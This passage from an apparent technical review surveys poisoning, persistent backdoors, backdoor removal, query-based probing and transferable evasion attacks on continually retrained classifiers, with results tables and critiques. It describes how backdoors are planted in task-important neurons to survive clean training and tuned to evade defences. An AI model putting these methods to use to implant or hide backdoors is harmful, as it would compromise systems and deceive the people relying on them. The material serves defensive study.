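To defend against infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan look for signs of poisoning in how the model changes between updates. The size of the latest update is not enough to identify a poisoned task, because a large update could mean either that the new task is poisoned or that a clean task is correcting the effects of earlier poisoning.

Their defence, task-to-task verification, combines the last two updates so that the influence of everything before them cancels. The detection score is

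d_t = ‖D¹_t (w_t − w_{t−1}) − D²_t (w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})‖

The matrices D¹_t and D²_t depend on the penalties and on how sharply the error curves around each task's best parameters. In the one-number example with h = 1, they equal 2 and 1, and substituting the update rule gives d_t = |x_t − x_{t−1}|. The score compares the two latest tasks directly, no matter how badly earlier poison has distorted the model.

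The defence fails against the attack in the proof because, if the attacker shifts every task by the same amount, consecutive tasks agree and the score stays at zero.

When the score is unusually high, the defender cannot tell which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the algorithm discards both updates and returns to the model from before them. Like Pawlak and colleagues' method of restoring a saved model, this loses whatever the learner gained from a clean task. For linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most of the order of

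K² / (εT)

where ε is the allowed probability of any false alarm during the whole sequence. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples the bound, and doubling the length of the sequence halves it. Some poison can still slip under the threshold, but its effect fades as clean tasks accumulate. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot see the next task's data while poisoning the current one, which might not hold for an attacker who supplies several batches in a row.

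They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 tasks of 500 images, with ten randomly chosen tasks poisoned. For CIFAR-100, they used a pretrained image model and trained only its final layer. The defence flagged a task when its score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five. It detected every attack on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 it kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked learner. Accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect the attacks on CIFAR-100, because it remained fairly stable under them.

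The CIFAR-100 attack was crude, however. It added 10 to each of the 768 features of every image in a poisoned task and was not designed to keep the score low. It also changed the inputs, while the theorem covers only changes to labels. Because the sequence had a fixed length, ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could be the start of either an infrequent attack or a frequent one.

### Reducing sensitivity to vulnerable features

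Discarding tasks is useless if the attacker poisons nearly all of them. For frequent attacks that add bounded noise without shifting the average, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty to make the model less sensitive to the noise. In linear regression, the effect of label noise on the model in a given direction is proportional to

γ / [n (λ + γ)²]

Here n is the number of examples, γ measures how much the data varies in that direction, and λ is the strength of the penalty there. The attacker does best by putting the whole budget into the direction where this quantity is largest. The defender responds by raising λ in the most sensitive directions until they are all equally sensitive, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. The model then learns more slowly in those directions, so the defence balances learning speed against protection.

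Hu and Duan describe the result as faster convergence than with a standard penalty equivalent to EWC. But for a fixed budget, the error bounds for both methods fall in proportion to 1/T. The defence improves only the constant, mainly by preventing one badly measured direction from determining the whole error. The comparison holds for a special case in which the protected directions stay the same over time. In a simulation with eight parameters and ten tasks, the defence gave lower error than the EWC penalty. The data varied about a hundred times more in some directions than in others, a condition under which the defence should help most.

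On CIFAR-100, with every task open to attack, the defence also improved accuracy over ordinary EWC. The replay method iCaRL did much worse than either, although it had done better than EWC when only ten tasks were poisoned. Hu and Duan attribute its failure to the lack of a penalty on parameter changes. The contents of the buffer probably matter too. When attacks are rare, most stored examples are clean and help correct the model, but when every task is poisoned, the learner also replays poisoned examples. The protection that Pawlak and colleagues found in replay may therefore depend on the attacker reaching only one task.

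Neither defence addresses backdoors. Excess risk measures error on ordinary data, where a backdoor has almost no effect, so a model could converge as the theorems guarantee and still contain one. Probing has no role in the game either, because the attacker already knows the model. An attacker without that knowledge would have to acquire it, and might do less damage until then.

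## Backdoors that survive later training

A learner that forgets January's malware might also forget a backdoor planted in January. If this happened reliably, a vendor could remove backdoors just by continuing its monthly updates. Huiying Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) that fine-tuning a backdoored model on new data made it forget the backdoor. Researchers have since designed backdoors to last, and at least one still works after the model has trained on more than thirty clean tasks. Another lasted well in its designers' tests but did much worse when other researchers tried it on different learners.

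### Why clean training weakens a backdoor

It is not obvious that clean training should affect a backdoor at all, since clean data contains no triggers. As an illustration, take a very simple malware classifier that scores how harmless a file looks:

s = a·u + b·v

Here u measures the ordinary evidence that the file is harmless, and v is 1 if the file carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training data so that b is large. Each training step changes b by an amount proportional to v, which is 0 for every clean file, so b stays the same however long the vendor trains on clean files.

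In a neural network, many of the same parameters process both triggers and ordinary features. Training on a new task changes those parameters and can disturb the response to the trigger as a side effect. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a linear approximation of this process. The output for an input x changes by roughly

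f_new(x) − f_old(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · (θ_new − θ_old)

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If x carries a trigger, the backdoor survives when this product is small. That happens if later training hardly moves the parameters the backdoor depends on.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) tested three older attacks on a learner using Learning without Forgetting (LwF). They planted each backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and mapped which part of a dog photograph most influenced the model's prediction. At first, the trigger in the corner had the most influence, and the model classified the photograph as a cat. After two or three more tasks, the model relied mostly on the dog's face and classified the photograph correctly again.

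The fading was less complete than the photograph suggests. The three attacks became less successful as the sequence went on, but they still succeeded 73% to 75% of the time on average across the five tasks.

### Two attacks designed to last

Guo and colleagues then designed two attacks of their own, which differ mainly in how much of the training the attacker can influence.

In the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training error. Developers often reuse public code without changing it, so the attacker may never see their data or their model. The tampered code adds triggers to a few of the developer's own training images and minimizes

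error on clean images + λ × error on triggered images

The second error is measured against the attacker's chosen label, and λ sets its weight. The code also limits how far each new task can raise this combined error on earlier tasks. The attack runs during every task, so none of the training is clean, and it does not show that a backdoor can survive clean training.

The Latent Task Backdoor is a better test of survival because the attacker controls the training for only one task and every other task is clean. Someone who publishes a pretrained model for others to build on would have this kind of control. The attacker wants to place the backdoor in neurons that later training will not change, but cannot observe the later tasks, so the attack selects the neurons that matter most to the current task. It finds them with the same kind of estimate that EWC uses to select which parameters to protect.

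This works because tasks share few important neurons. Guo and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-10 tasks with A-GEM, a version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient method that needs less computation. Any two tasks shared at most 6.4% of the neurons they relied on. Over the four later tasks, neurons important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones. The backdoor's error stayed low throughout when the attack used the important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onward when it used random ones. A-GEM has no penalty on parameter changes, so the backdoor survived without one.

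Both attacks require the attacker to supply the vendor's code or run part of its training, so a criminal who can only upload files to a malware-detection vendor's feed cannot carry out either one.

### Results over five to ten tasks

Guo and colleagues tested both attacks on six learners. Four use regularization or related methods: EWC, LwF, synaptic intelligence (SI), which resembles EWC, and XdG, which switches on a different set of neurons for each task. The other two are A-GEM and deep generative replay (DGR), which replays imitation images. The main tests put a small square trigger on 5% of the first task's images. These were the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, in percent:

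| Learner | Clean accuracy, no attack | Latent: clean accuracy | Latent: attack success | Blind: clean accuracy | Blind: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 81 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| EWC | 86 | 82 | 90 | 82 | 95 |
| XdG | 86 | 78 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| LwF | 88 | 83 | 90 | 84 | 95 |
| DGR | 64 | 63 | 89 | 59 | 94 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 88 | 93 | 88 | 92 |

Across all the datasets and both network types, the Latent Task Backdoor succeeded 82% to 95% of the time and the Blind Task Backdoor 85% to 99%. The latent attack also worked when the trigger changed position and colour, and when it was an orange ball in a real photograph, although success was a few percentage points lower. These variations needed triggers on 10% to 15% of the images.

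The latent backdoor still faded, but slowly. In tests that planted it at different stages of the sequence, its success rate fell by less than two percentage points per task on average. In a text classifier that learned ten tasks, adding a baseball player's name to hockey posts made the model label them as baseball. This worked 93.4% of the time on average, but 85% after the last task. These sequences are too short to show whether the backdoor would last through a year of weekly updates.

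The attack is also easier to detect than a backdoor ideally should be, because it lowers accuracy. On a five-task version of the MNIST digits, EWC's accuracy was almost perfect without an attack but only 91% to 92% with the latent backdoor. A vendor who knew what accuracy to expect would notice a drop of eight or nine points.

Two defences did little against the latent backdoor. SentiNet finds the part of an image that most affects the prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the model gives all of those images the same label, that part is probably a trigger. I-BAU searches for small input changes that cause the most errors, then retrains the model to resist them. Attack success fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU.

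However, Guo and colleagues had changed the attack's training in advance to evade each defence. They report no results for the unmodified attack, and they tested only one network, one dataset and one learner. I-BAU is also a fairly easy defence to survive. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on eight other backdoors in models trained only once, the attacks still succeeded 34% of the time on average, and two remained more than 90% effective.

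### How protection against forgetting can protect a backdoor

Methods that reduce forgetting can make a backdoor hard to remove, because they preserve planted knowledge along with the rest. For example, *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a learner has frozen the part of its network that learned a poisoned task, later training cannot repair that part.

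An earlier attack used backdoors to imitate forgetting. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) poisoned a continual learner so that it misclassified images from a chosen task when the attacker added a trigger to them. The model seemed to have forgotten the task only when the trigger was present, which the researchers called a false memory. The attacker could control how much the model seemed to forget by choosing how many test images to alter.

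*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses protection against forgetting to attack learners that classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node partly from the features of its neighbours, so the trigger is a small group of fake nodes attached to the target node.

The attacker fully controls training on the first task, as in the latent attack, but has no access afterward. Before planting the backdoor, the attacker adjusts the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the parameters in much the same direction as learning the clean first task. Later updates that preserve the clean task should also preserve the backdoor. The attacker also adjusts the trigger so that its effect stays consistent across the network's layers.

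The argument for persistence compares two errors. Let Φ be the backdoor's error after the first task minus the clean error on that task. Li and colleagues prove that after any number of later tasks

backdoor error ≤ clean error after task 1 + δ + Φ + drift

Here δ is how much the learner lets its clean error on the first task grow, and drift increases with the total size of the later parameter changes. A method that prevents forgetting keeps δ small, and the attacker makes Φ small by choosing the trigger well. The bound is useful only if the drift is also small. Li and colleagues expect methods against forgetting to keep it small, but the drift might be too large if the learner has to change a lot over a long sequence.

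The backdoor hardly faded in these tests, which used sequences of 20 or 35 tasks with two classes each. At the end of the sequence, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on every learner and dataset in the main results, and clean accuracy was never more than 2.4 points below that of an unattacked learner. The success rate stayed high when the order of the tasks was shuffled.

Retraining on the first task partway through the sequence made the backdoor stronger. Li and colleagues describe this as harmless retraining that revives the backdoor, but they also describe the repeated task as poisoned. If its data still contained triggered examples, the learner was being trained on more poisoned data.

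They also tried five defences. One, a later method that Umer and Polikar designed for continual learners under attack, lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.5% to 96.8% when the model was given the task each input came from. The most effective defence, A²GBD, lowered it to 91.8% but reduced clean accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

### Filtering each task before training

A defender could instead try to keep the backdoor out. Lin and colleagues keep a large pretrained image model fixed and add a small module, called an expert, for each task. Before training an expert, their defence divides each class's images into two groups by their features. Images that share a trigger tend to have similar features, so the defence treats the tighter group as suspicious. It treats neither group as suspicious if the two are similar in size and the class is not unusually large.

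The expert first trains on the remaining images. The defence then relabels each suspicious image using the experts' predictions, and returns it to the training data if training on it would change the classifier in much the same way as a typical image of its new class would. At test time, the system chooses an expert by comparing the input with stored class averages. Choosing the most confident expert would be riskier because a trigger can make the wrong expert very confident.

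Lin and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 5% of the images poisoned in every task. They used a classic backdoor called BadNets, the Latent Task Backdoor and a newer attack called CBACL. No attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 90%.

The best evidence that the filter works comes from a smaller test on CIFAR-100 with three random seeds. BadNets attacks on the same kind of expanding network succeeded 27.5% of the time without the defence and 0.08% of the time with it. Relabelling images made little difference in this test. Without relabelling, the defence still kept the success rate to 0.14%, and accuracy was slightly higher.

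The wider comparison with other methods is less reliable. It uses a single seed, and each new expert trains for six passes over the data, while the other methods were set to train for one. Some learners with no backdoor defence also did well. BadNets succeeded against ER-ACE 52% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8% on CIFAR-100, so a low success rate does not always mean that a defence is working.

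The poisoned images may also have been unusually easy to find. The filter marks an image as suspicious if its label does not belong to the current task. In one of the experiments, the attacker's target was class 0, which belongs to the first task. If the main tests also used one fixed target, every poisoned image in the later tasks would have had a label from outside the current task, and the filter could have found them all without examining any features. A malware vendor could not use this check because "benign" is a valid label every month.

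The defence also depends on a clean pretrained image model, but one of the main uses of the Latent Task Backdoor is to plant a backdoor in a pretrained model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who alter image features to evade the filter.

### Removing a backdoor that is already there

Backdoors are hard to remove from a trained model partly because defenders can mistake a suppressed backdoor for a removed one. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a retuning attack, which trains the cleaned model for a few more passes on data containing a small number of poisoned examples. A model that never had a backdoor resists this training, so a cleaned model that quickly returns to the attacker's behaviour must have kept some trace of the old backdoor.

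Most of the existing defenses tested failed. Across ten kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 11%, but retuning raised it again to 78%, and an attacker who could only send inputs and read outputs could raise it to 46%.

Zhu and colleagues treat clean learning, backdoor learning and removal as three successive tasks, and ask how removal must change the model so that it forgets only the backdoor. Under the approximation above, removal should move the parameters directly against the change the backdoor caused and at right angles to the changes clean learning caused. The resulting model should match a clean model on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

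The defender has neither the trigger nor the clean model, so the BI-BAU method estimates what a triggered image would look like. It searches for small changes to an image that make the backdoored model give the wrong answer without changing the image's meaning. It then trains the model to label these altered images correctly, with penalties that protect clean knowledge and encourage change in the parameters linked to the backdoor. The defender needs 5% of the clean training data.

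| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success after removal | After retuning | After query-based reactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.3 | 97.0 | – | – |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| BI-BAU, target label unknown | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Removal using the real triggers | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

BI-BAU works almost as well as a defense that uses the attacker's real triggers, but it lowers clean accuracy by six points. It is also less effective in some cases. Retuning restored the attack's success rate to 34% for a backdoor called SIG and to 55% for BadNets in a larger vision model.

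Removing a backdoor lowers clean accuracy more when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. Zhu and colleagues built attacks with as much overlap as they could. BI-BAU still cut the attack success rate to about 6%, but clean accuracy dropped from 92% to 75%. The Latent Task Backdoor and BadGCL both deliberately create this overlap, one by using neurons important to the clean task and the other by matching its direction of learning. Removing them might therefore reduce clean accuracy especially sharply, though BI-BAU has not been tested on either.

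All of these models learned their classes in one round of training, and the experiments did not continue with new tasks after backdoor removal. If a continual learner keeps no old examples, the defender may lack the clean data needed to protect earlier tasks. The next monthly update could also act as a retuning attack if a few poisoned files were still arriving.

### Why the studies disagree

Three studies tested versions of the Latent Task Backdoor, with very different results:

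| Study and data | Learners | Number of tasks | Does the model know the task at test time? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Six learners | 5 | Apparently yes | 82–94% |
| Li and colleagues, graphs | Three graph learners | 20 or 35 | Yes | 78–85% |
| Li and colleagues, graphs | Two graph learners | 20 or 35 | No | 3–6% |
| Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Five learners with stored examples and no backdoor defence | 5 | No | 9–25% |

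Sequence length cannot be the main reason, because the backdoor did well over 35 tasks in one test and badly over five in another. Whether the model knows the task at test time matters much more. If it does, it only has to choose between that task's two classes, so even a random guess would give the attacker's label about half the time. Several older graph attacks ended with success rates of 50% to 60% in this setting, which may mean that they no longer had any effect. A model that does not know the task has to choose among all the classes it has learned, and the attacker's label is one of up to 70.

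The learner may also forget the attacker's target class, in which case it will rarely predict that class, with or without a trigger. On one graph dataset, the adapted latent attack left a learner with 39% clean accuracy, compared with 78% for an unattacked learner. The attack may therefore have failed because it damaged the learner, not because clean training removed the backdoor. Li and colleagues adapted the attack from images to graphs, so a better adaptation might have lasted longer.

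The type of learner probably also matters. Two of the studies tested A-GEM on the same five-task split of CIFAR-10. The latent attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the whole network was trainable, but only 20% when most of it was a frozen pretrained model. Freezing leaves far fewer neurons for the attack to use. The two tests also differed in training length and in whether the model was given the task identity, so they do not show how much of the gap is due to freezing.

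The attacker's access explains most of the remaining differences. The older attacks that faded had poisoned only the first task. The Blind Task Backdoor influences every update, and Lin and colleagues add fresh poison to every task, so neither shows how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops interfering. The Latent Task Backdoor and BadGCL do show this, but in both the attacker has complete control of one round of training.

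A malware classifier differs from most of these learners because its two labels never change. Every update trains it on the "benign" label again, so it cannot forget the attacker's target label. The closest experiment is probably Guo and colleagues' test on ten versions of the MNIST digits with rearranged pixels, where every task includes all ten labels. The latent backdoor succeeded 85% to 93% of the time in that experiment.

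An attacker who can only upload files to the vendor's feed has to rely on ordinary poisoning, which fades sooner. But that attacker can upload new files every month, and the retuning results suggest that a few poisoned ones may be enough to restore a backdoor that seemed to be gone.

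## Probing a classifier that keeps retraining

An attacker who probes a classifier needs only the access a customer has. Each update changes the model the attacker has been studying, and the evidence supports frequent retraining as a defence when the defender retrains on correctly labelled examples of the attack. When an update trains the model on something else, such as new classes, inputs that evaded the old model often still evade the updated one.

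### Seed, explore, exploit

In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) treated probing as a learning problem with three stages. Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses and the range of each, but not the type of classifier, its parameters or its training data. Each query returns only "accept" or "reject". The attacker also has a query budget, the number of probes it can send before the defender notices or resources run out.

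In the seed stage, the attacker finds an input that the classifier accepts. For a spam filter, this could be an email from the attacker's own inbox. In the explore stage, the attacker uses the query budget for probes that show where the classifier accepts and rejects inputs. In the exploit stage, the attacker uses the results to produce far more inputs that should pass.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested two attacks of this kind. The Anchor Points attack reuses successful probes. The attacker adds random noise to an accepted input, submits the result, and keeps it if the classifier accepts it. The size of the noise at probe i is

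R_i = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (probes accepted so far / i)

The search widens when most probes succeed and narrows when most fail. To attack, the adversary picks two accepted inputs, adds a little noise to each, and submits a random blend of the two.

The Reverse Engineering attack fits a surrogate model instead. The attacker starts with one accepted input and one rejected input, finds the midpoint between them, and moves a short random distance at right angles to the line joining them. The resulting probe should lie near the classifier's decision boundary, where an answer gives the most information. The attacker repeats this with other pairs, then trains the surrogate, a linear classifier, on all the answers. The attacker can then test any number of candidate attacks on the surrogate without using another query.

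An attacker can reuse probes without building a model of the classifier, but the resulting attacks resemble one another. In one test, the defender blocked every input close to any of 2,000 earlier attacks. This stopped about 45% of new Anchor Points attacks, which reuse probes, on average. On eight of the ten datasets, it stopped none of the attacks built with a surrogate model.

### What a thousand queries achieved

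Seven of the ten datasets were ordinary classification problems. The other three came from security: spam email, network intrusions, and a CAPTCHA that tells people from bots by their mouse movements. The attacker had 1,000 probes and then submitted 2,000 attack inputs. On average, 97.7% of the Anchor Points attacks and 91.2% of the surrogate-based attacks evaded detection by a linear classifier.

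The type of classifier sometimes mattered a great deal. These are the evasion rates on the three security datasets, in percent:

| Defender's classifier | Spam: reused probes | Spam: surrogate | Intrusions: reused probes | Intrusions: surrogate | CAPTCHA: reused probes | CAPTCHA: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93 | 71 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 97 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
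| Decision tree | 8 | 11 | 89 | 54 | 97 | 83 |
| Random forest | 99 | 98 | 92 | 27 | 93 | 89 |
| Google's prediction service | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |

The decision tree for spam relied on a few features that the random changes tended to miss. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave almost no protection on the same data.

The attacks could succeed even when the surrogate was inaccurate. On the intrusion data, the surrogate for the linear classifier labelled only 55% of the original examples correctly, yet 93% of the attacks based on it succeeded. On the three datasets where this attack had been weakest, sending more probes raised the success rate to about 85% at roughly 1,500, after which it levelled off.

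These rates probably overstate the danger to a malware detector. The test counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier accepted the input, whether or not it would work as spam or as an intrusion. On five of the ten datasets, the linear classifier accepted more than 90% of the exploratory probes, so it was easy to find more inputs it would accept. A malware author also has to keep the program working, which left Yang and colleagues' attacker very few features to alter.

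### Five rounds of attack and retraining

Once an attack works, the attacker sends more of it, and the incoming data changes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) studied this as adversarial drift in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*. Only the malicious inputs change in adversarial drift, and how they change depends on the classifier in use, whereas ordinary drift can affect any part of the data for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If the malware vendor had released a different model in March, it would have faced different attacks in April.

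The simulated contest between attacker and defender ran for five rounds of 20,000 inputs each, and half of the traffic was malicious. In each round, the attacker first hid probes among ordinary traffic, then switched to a full attack halfway through. The defender could retrain during the attack. The attacker then probed the new model and began again.

The attacker also tried to avoid detectors that flag inputs near the decision boundary. It trained several models on the classifier's responses to its probes and discarded the probes on which those models disagreed, keeping only those the classifier was most likely to accept with high confidence.

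Average accuracy over the five rounds was as follows, in percent:

| Defender's method | Synthetic data | CAPTCHA | Phishing websites | Digits 0 and 8 | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrains | 55 | 55 | 51 | 53 | 0 |
| Watches for uncertain inputs | 55 | 55 | 62 | 73 | 0–2 |
| Labels every input | 95 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 100 |
| Predict-Detect, same feature split | 88 | 96 | 93 | 91 | 5–7 |
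| Predict-Detect, new feature split | 91 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 5 |

Without retraining, the classifier did little better than one that accepted everything. Retraining on labelled attacks restored its accuracy and made the attacker's knowledge of it outdated until the attacker probed the new model.

Predict-Detect divides the features between a public model, which gives the verdicts users see, and a hidden one. Probes reveal only which features affect the public model's verdicts, so the hidden model may still classify an attack as malicious after it passes the public one. When the two models disagree unusually often, the defender labels the next 1,000 inputs and retrains if accuracy has dropped.

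This works only if the attacker fails to imitate the hidden features. In the 2017 experiments, the attacker's first accepted input was a random point, not a legitimate example. If the 2018 simulation also started from a random point, that may have made its attacks easier to detect. An attacker who began with a real legitimate email and changed it only slightly would copy many of the hidden features without knowing which ones mattered.

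The simulated attacker also started each round with a new set of probes, so the results do not show how many queries it would take to repair an old attack. Dividing the features differently after each round improved accuracy by about two points but exposed previously hidden features. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker could combine this information over several rounds, but they did not test such an attack.

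### When the attacker's inputs become training data

Retraining on attacks also gives the attacker some influence over the next model, and the amount depends on which inputs the defender labels. In one test, 5% of the traffic was malicious and the defender could label only 25 of the 500 inputs collected after an alarm. Random selection gave a training set that was 4% malicious. This rose to 48% when the defender took up to half of the labels from inputs on which the two Predict-Detect models disagreed.

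The second approach caught attacks better, raising the F-measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.66 to 0.84. About half of the new training data then came from the attacker, which helps the defender as long as the labels are correct. But if the attacker could also mislead whoever assigns the labels, the same selection rule would concentrate poison in the training set. Sethi and Kantardzic left attacks on labelling and retraining to future work, and their simulation does not cover an attacker who uses probe results to design poison.

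Retraining on correct labels can still fail, because an attack can become too similar to legitimate data. In Sethi and Kantardzic's two-feature example, legitimate messages have the values (1, 1) and spam has (0, 0). If the filter checks both features, an attacker who probes it enough learns to send spam with (1, 1). No classifier can then separate the two using those features, and training the filter to reject the new spam would make it reject legitimate mail too. Sethi and Kantardzic call this data nullification.

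A filter that checks only the first feature is easier to evade, but the attacker cannot learn from its outputs that the second feature matters. Some of the new spam will probably have the values (1, 0), and the defender can retrain on the second feature to catch it. A filter that is harder to evade at first can therefore be harder to repair later, so *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes measuring recovery time and how separable the data remains, as well as accuracy.

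### Evasive inputs that survive an update

The simulated defender recovered by training on the attacks. Many continual learners update for other reasons, such as adding new classes, and may never train on an evasive input. Research on image classifiers shows what can happen in that case.

*Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that attackers could cause errors on both current and earlier tasks, in learners including EWC, LwF and iCaRL. In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025) tested whether images altered to fool an early model would also fool a much later one. Their learners trained on CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten classes each. The attacker had the parameters of an early model and tried to make the final model give any wrong answer.

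The simplest attack they used, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image x in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the model's error on the image and ε limits the change to each pixel. They also used AutoAttack, which combines four stronger methods. The table gives the share of images that fooled the final model, in percent, counting only images it had classified correctly before the attack:

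| Learner | One-step attack made on the first model | One-step attack made on the final model | AutoAttack made on the first model | AutoAttack made on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70 | 84 | 65 | 93 |
| GDumb | 70 | 80 | 11 | 97 |
| ER-ACE | 84 | 80 | 44 | 86 |
| ER-AML | 73 | 75 | 27 | 84 |

The simpler attack remained much more effective than AutoAttack after retraining. AutoAttack stops as soon as it fools the model it is attacking, so its changes may be too specific to that model to work well on another.

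Kim and Lee give two reasons why old attacks still work. Successive models are similar, so the same change pushes an image toward an error in each of them. The decision boundaries also become more complex as the learner adds classes, so a small change affects later models more.

However, the comparison may make old attacks look more durable than they are. Attacks made on the first model used images from only the first ten classes, while those made on the final model used images from all hundred. If the final model is less certain about its oldest classes, almost any change to those images might cause an error. On MNIST, old attacks worked well only against iCaRL, but attacks made on the final versions of the other three learners also succeeded less than 20% of the time.

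Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, also found that altered images remained largely effective as a learner added CIFAR-10 classes. The attacks' success rate rose after some updates and fell after others, depending on how similar the new classes were to the old ones.

### Forcing the same wrong answer for years

Making a later model give a particular wrong answer is harder than making it err in any way. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE, an attack designed to do the former. SAE produces one pattern that the attacker can add to any image and that should still lead to the chosen label after the learner has grown from 10 classes to 100.

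SAE adjusts the pattern to raise the first model's score for the target class while also moving the altered image closer in meaning to the name of that class and further from the names of other classes. It does the latter using CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, which keeps the pattern from depending too heavily on details of the first model. SAE also discards any training image that already resembles the target class, because it would misguide the adjustment.

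Across ten successive models, nine learners and ten target classes, SAE's success rate averaged 50.1% on CIFAR-100 and 29.7% on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. An attack that used only the first model's gradients averaged 21.6% on CIFAR-100.

These averages include the first model, which the attacker could inspect. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 35.5% without it. That figure appears to cover both datasets together, which would put success against the first model at about 80%. Updates therefore weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it.

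The attack's success also depended on the target. In a comparison across five learners, it succeeded 87% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 18% when it was "cloud". The reported rates are below 50% for five of the ten targets, although Liu and colleagues write that success exceeded 50% for every target.

Protection against forgetting can preserve this attack, just as it can preserve a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, SAE succeeded only 9% of the time against a learner with no such protection, which had forgotten most of its old classes and could rarely give the target label. It succeeded 85% of the time against PodNet, a learner that keeps new models close to old ones. Better memory doesn't fully explain the difference, because iCaRL had higher clean accuracy than PodNet but SAE succeeded against it only 36% of the time.

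SAE is only partly black-box, because the attacker needs the first model's parameters and the names of all the classes, including those the learner will add later. The attacker might get the parameters from a vendor that publishes an early model, or substitute a surrogate built from probes, though Liu and colleagues did not test a surrogate. The pattern is also fairly strong, with changes to each pixel up to four times as large as in Kim and Lee's CIFAR-100 tests. Halving that limit reduced the success rate for the target "skyscraper" from 77% to 54%.

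None of the updates in these image studies trained the model on the attack, which is probably the main reason they were less effective than retraining in Sethi and Kantardzic's simulation, although the data and classifiers also differed. An attacker who probes a malware vendor's live model risks giving the vendor examples of the attack to train on, but one who has prepared an evasive file on a private copy of an old model does not have to upload it until the day of the attack.

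### Adding defences without losing old ones

In adversarial training, defenders create evasive inputs and train the model to classify them correctly. Bunzel and Schwarte found that a version adapted for continual learning improved robustness by about 30% on average but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. In Liu and colleagues' tests on iCaRL, adversarial training reduced SAE's success rate from 71% to 41% and accuracy on unaltered images from 75% to 62%. Kim and Lee tried three versions designed for learners that add classes, but nearly half of the one-step attacks made on the ninth model still fooled the tenth.

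Learning to resist a new kind of attack can make a model forget how to resist earlier ones. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who learns about four kinds of attack in turn. The first limits the total change to an image, the second warps the image's shape, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth alters the image's colours. After the initial training, the defender briefly retrains the model whenever a new attack appears.

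To reduce forgetting, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the training error:

error on attacked images + λ × average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

The function h gives the model's raw score for each class, and the maximum is over all the altered images x′ that the attack allows. The penalty therefore grows with how far the attack can move the scores. The gap between the model's errors under two attacks is provably at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the scores, plus a term for sampling error. Reducing this movement can therefore protect the model against attacks not used in the current training.

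On CIFAR-10, they first retrained the model on only the newest attack each time. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without the penalty:

| After training on | No penalty: unaltered | No penalty: total-change attack | No penalty: warping | Penalty: unaltered | Penalty: total-change attack | Penalty: warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-change attack | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
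| Warping | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 87.2 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| Per-pixel attack | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 88.7 | 69.2 | 47.3 |
| Colour changes | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 90.5 | 61.6 | 25.8 |

Training the model to resist warping lowered its accuracy against the first attack by 24 points without the penalty and by less than 8 points with it. The model regained its resistance to the first attack when it trained on the per-pixel attack, probably because the two attacks are similar. Even with the penalty, its resistance to warping kept falling, from 61.5% to 25.8% after two more updates.

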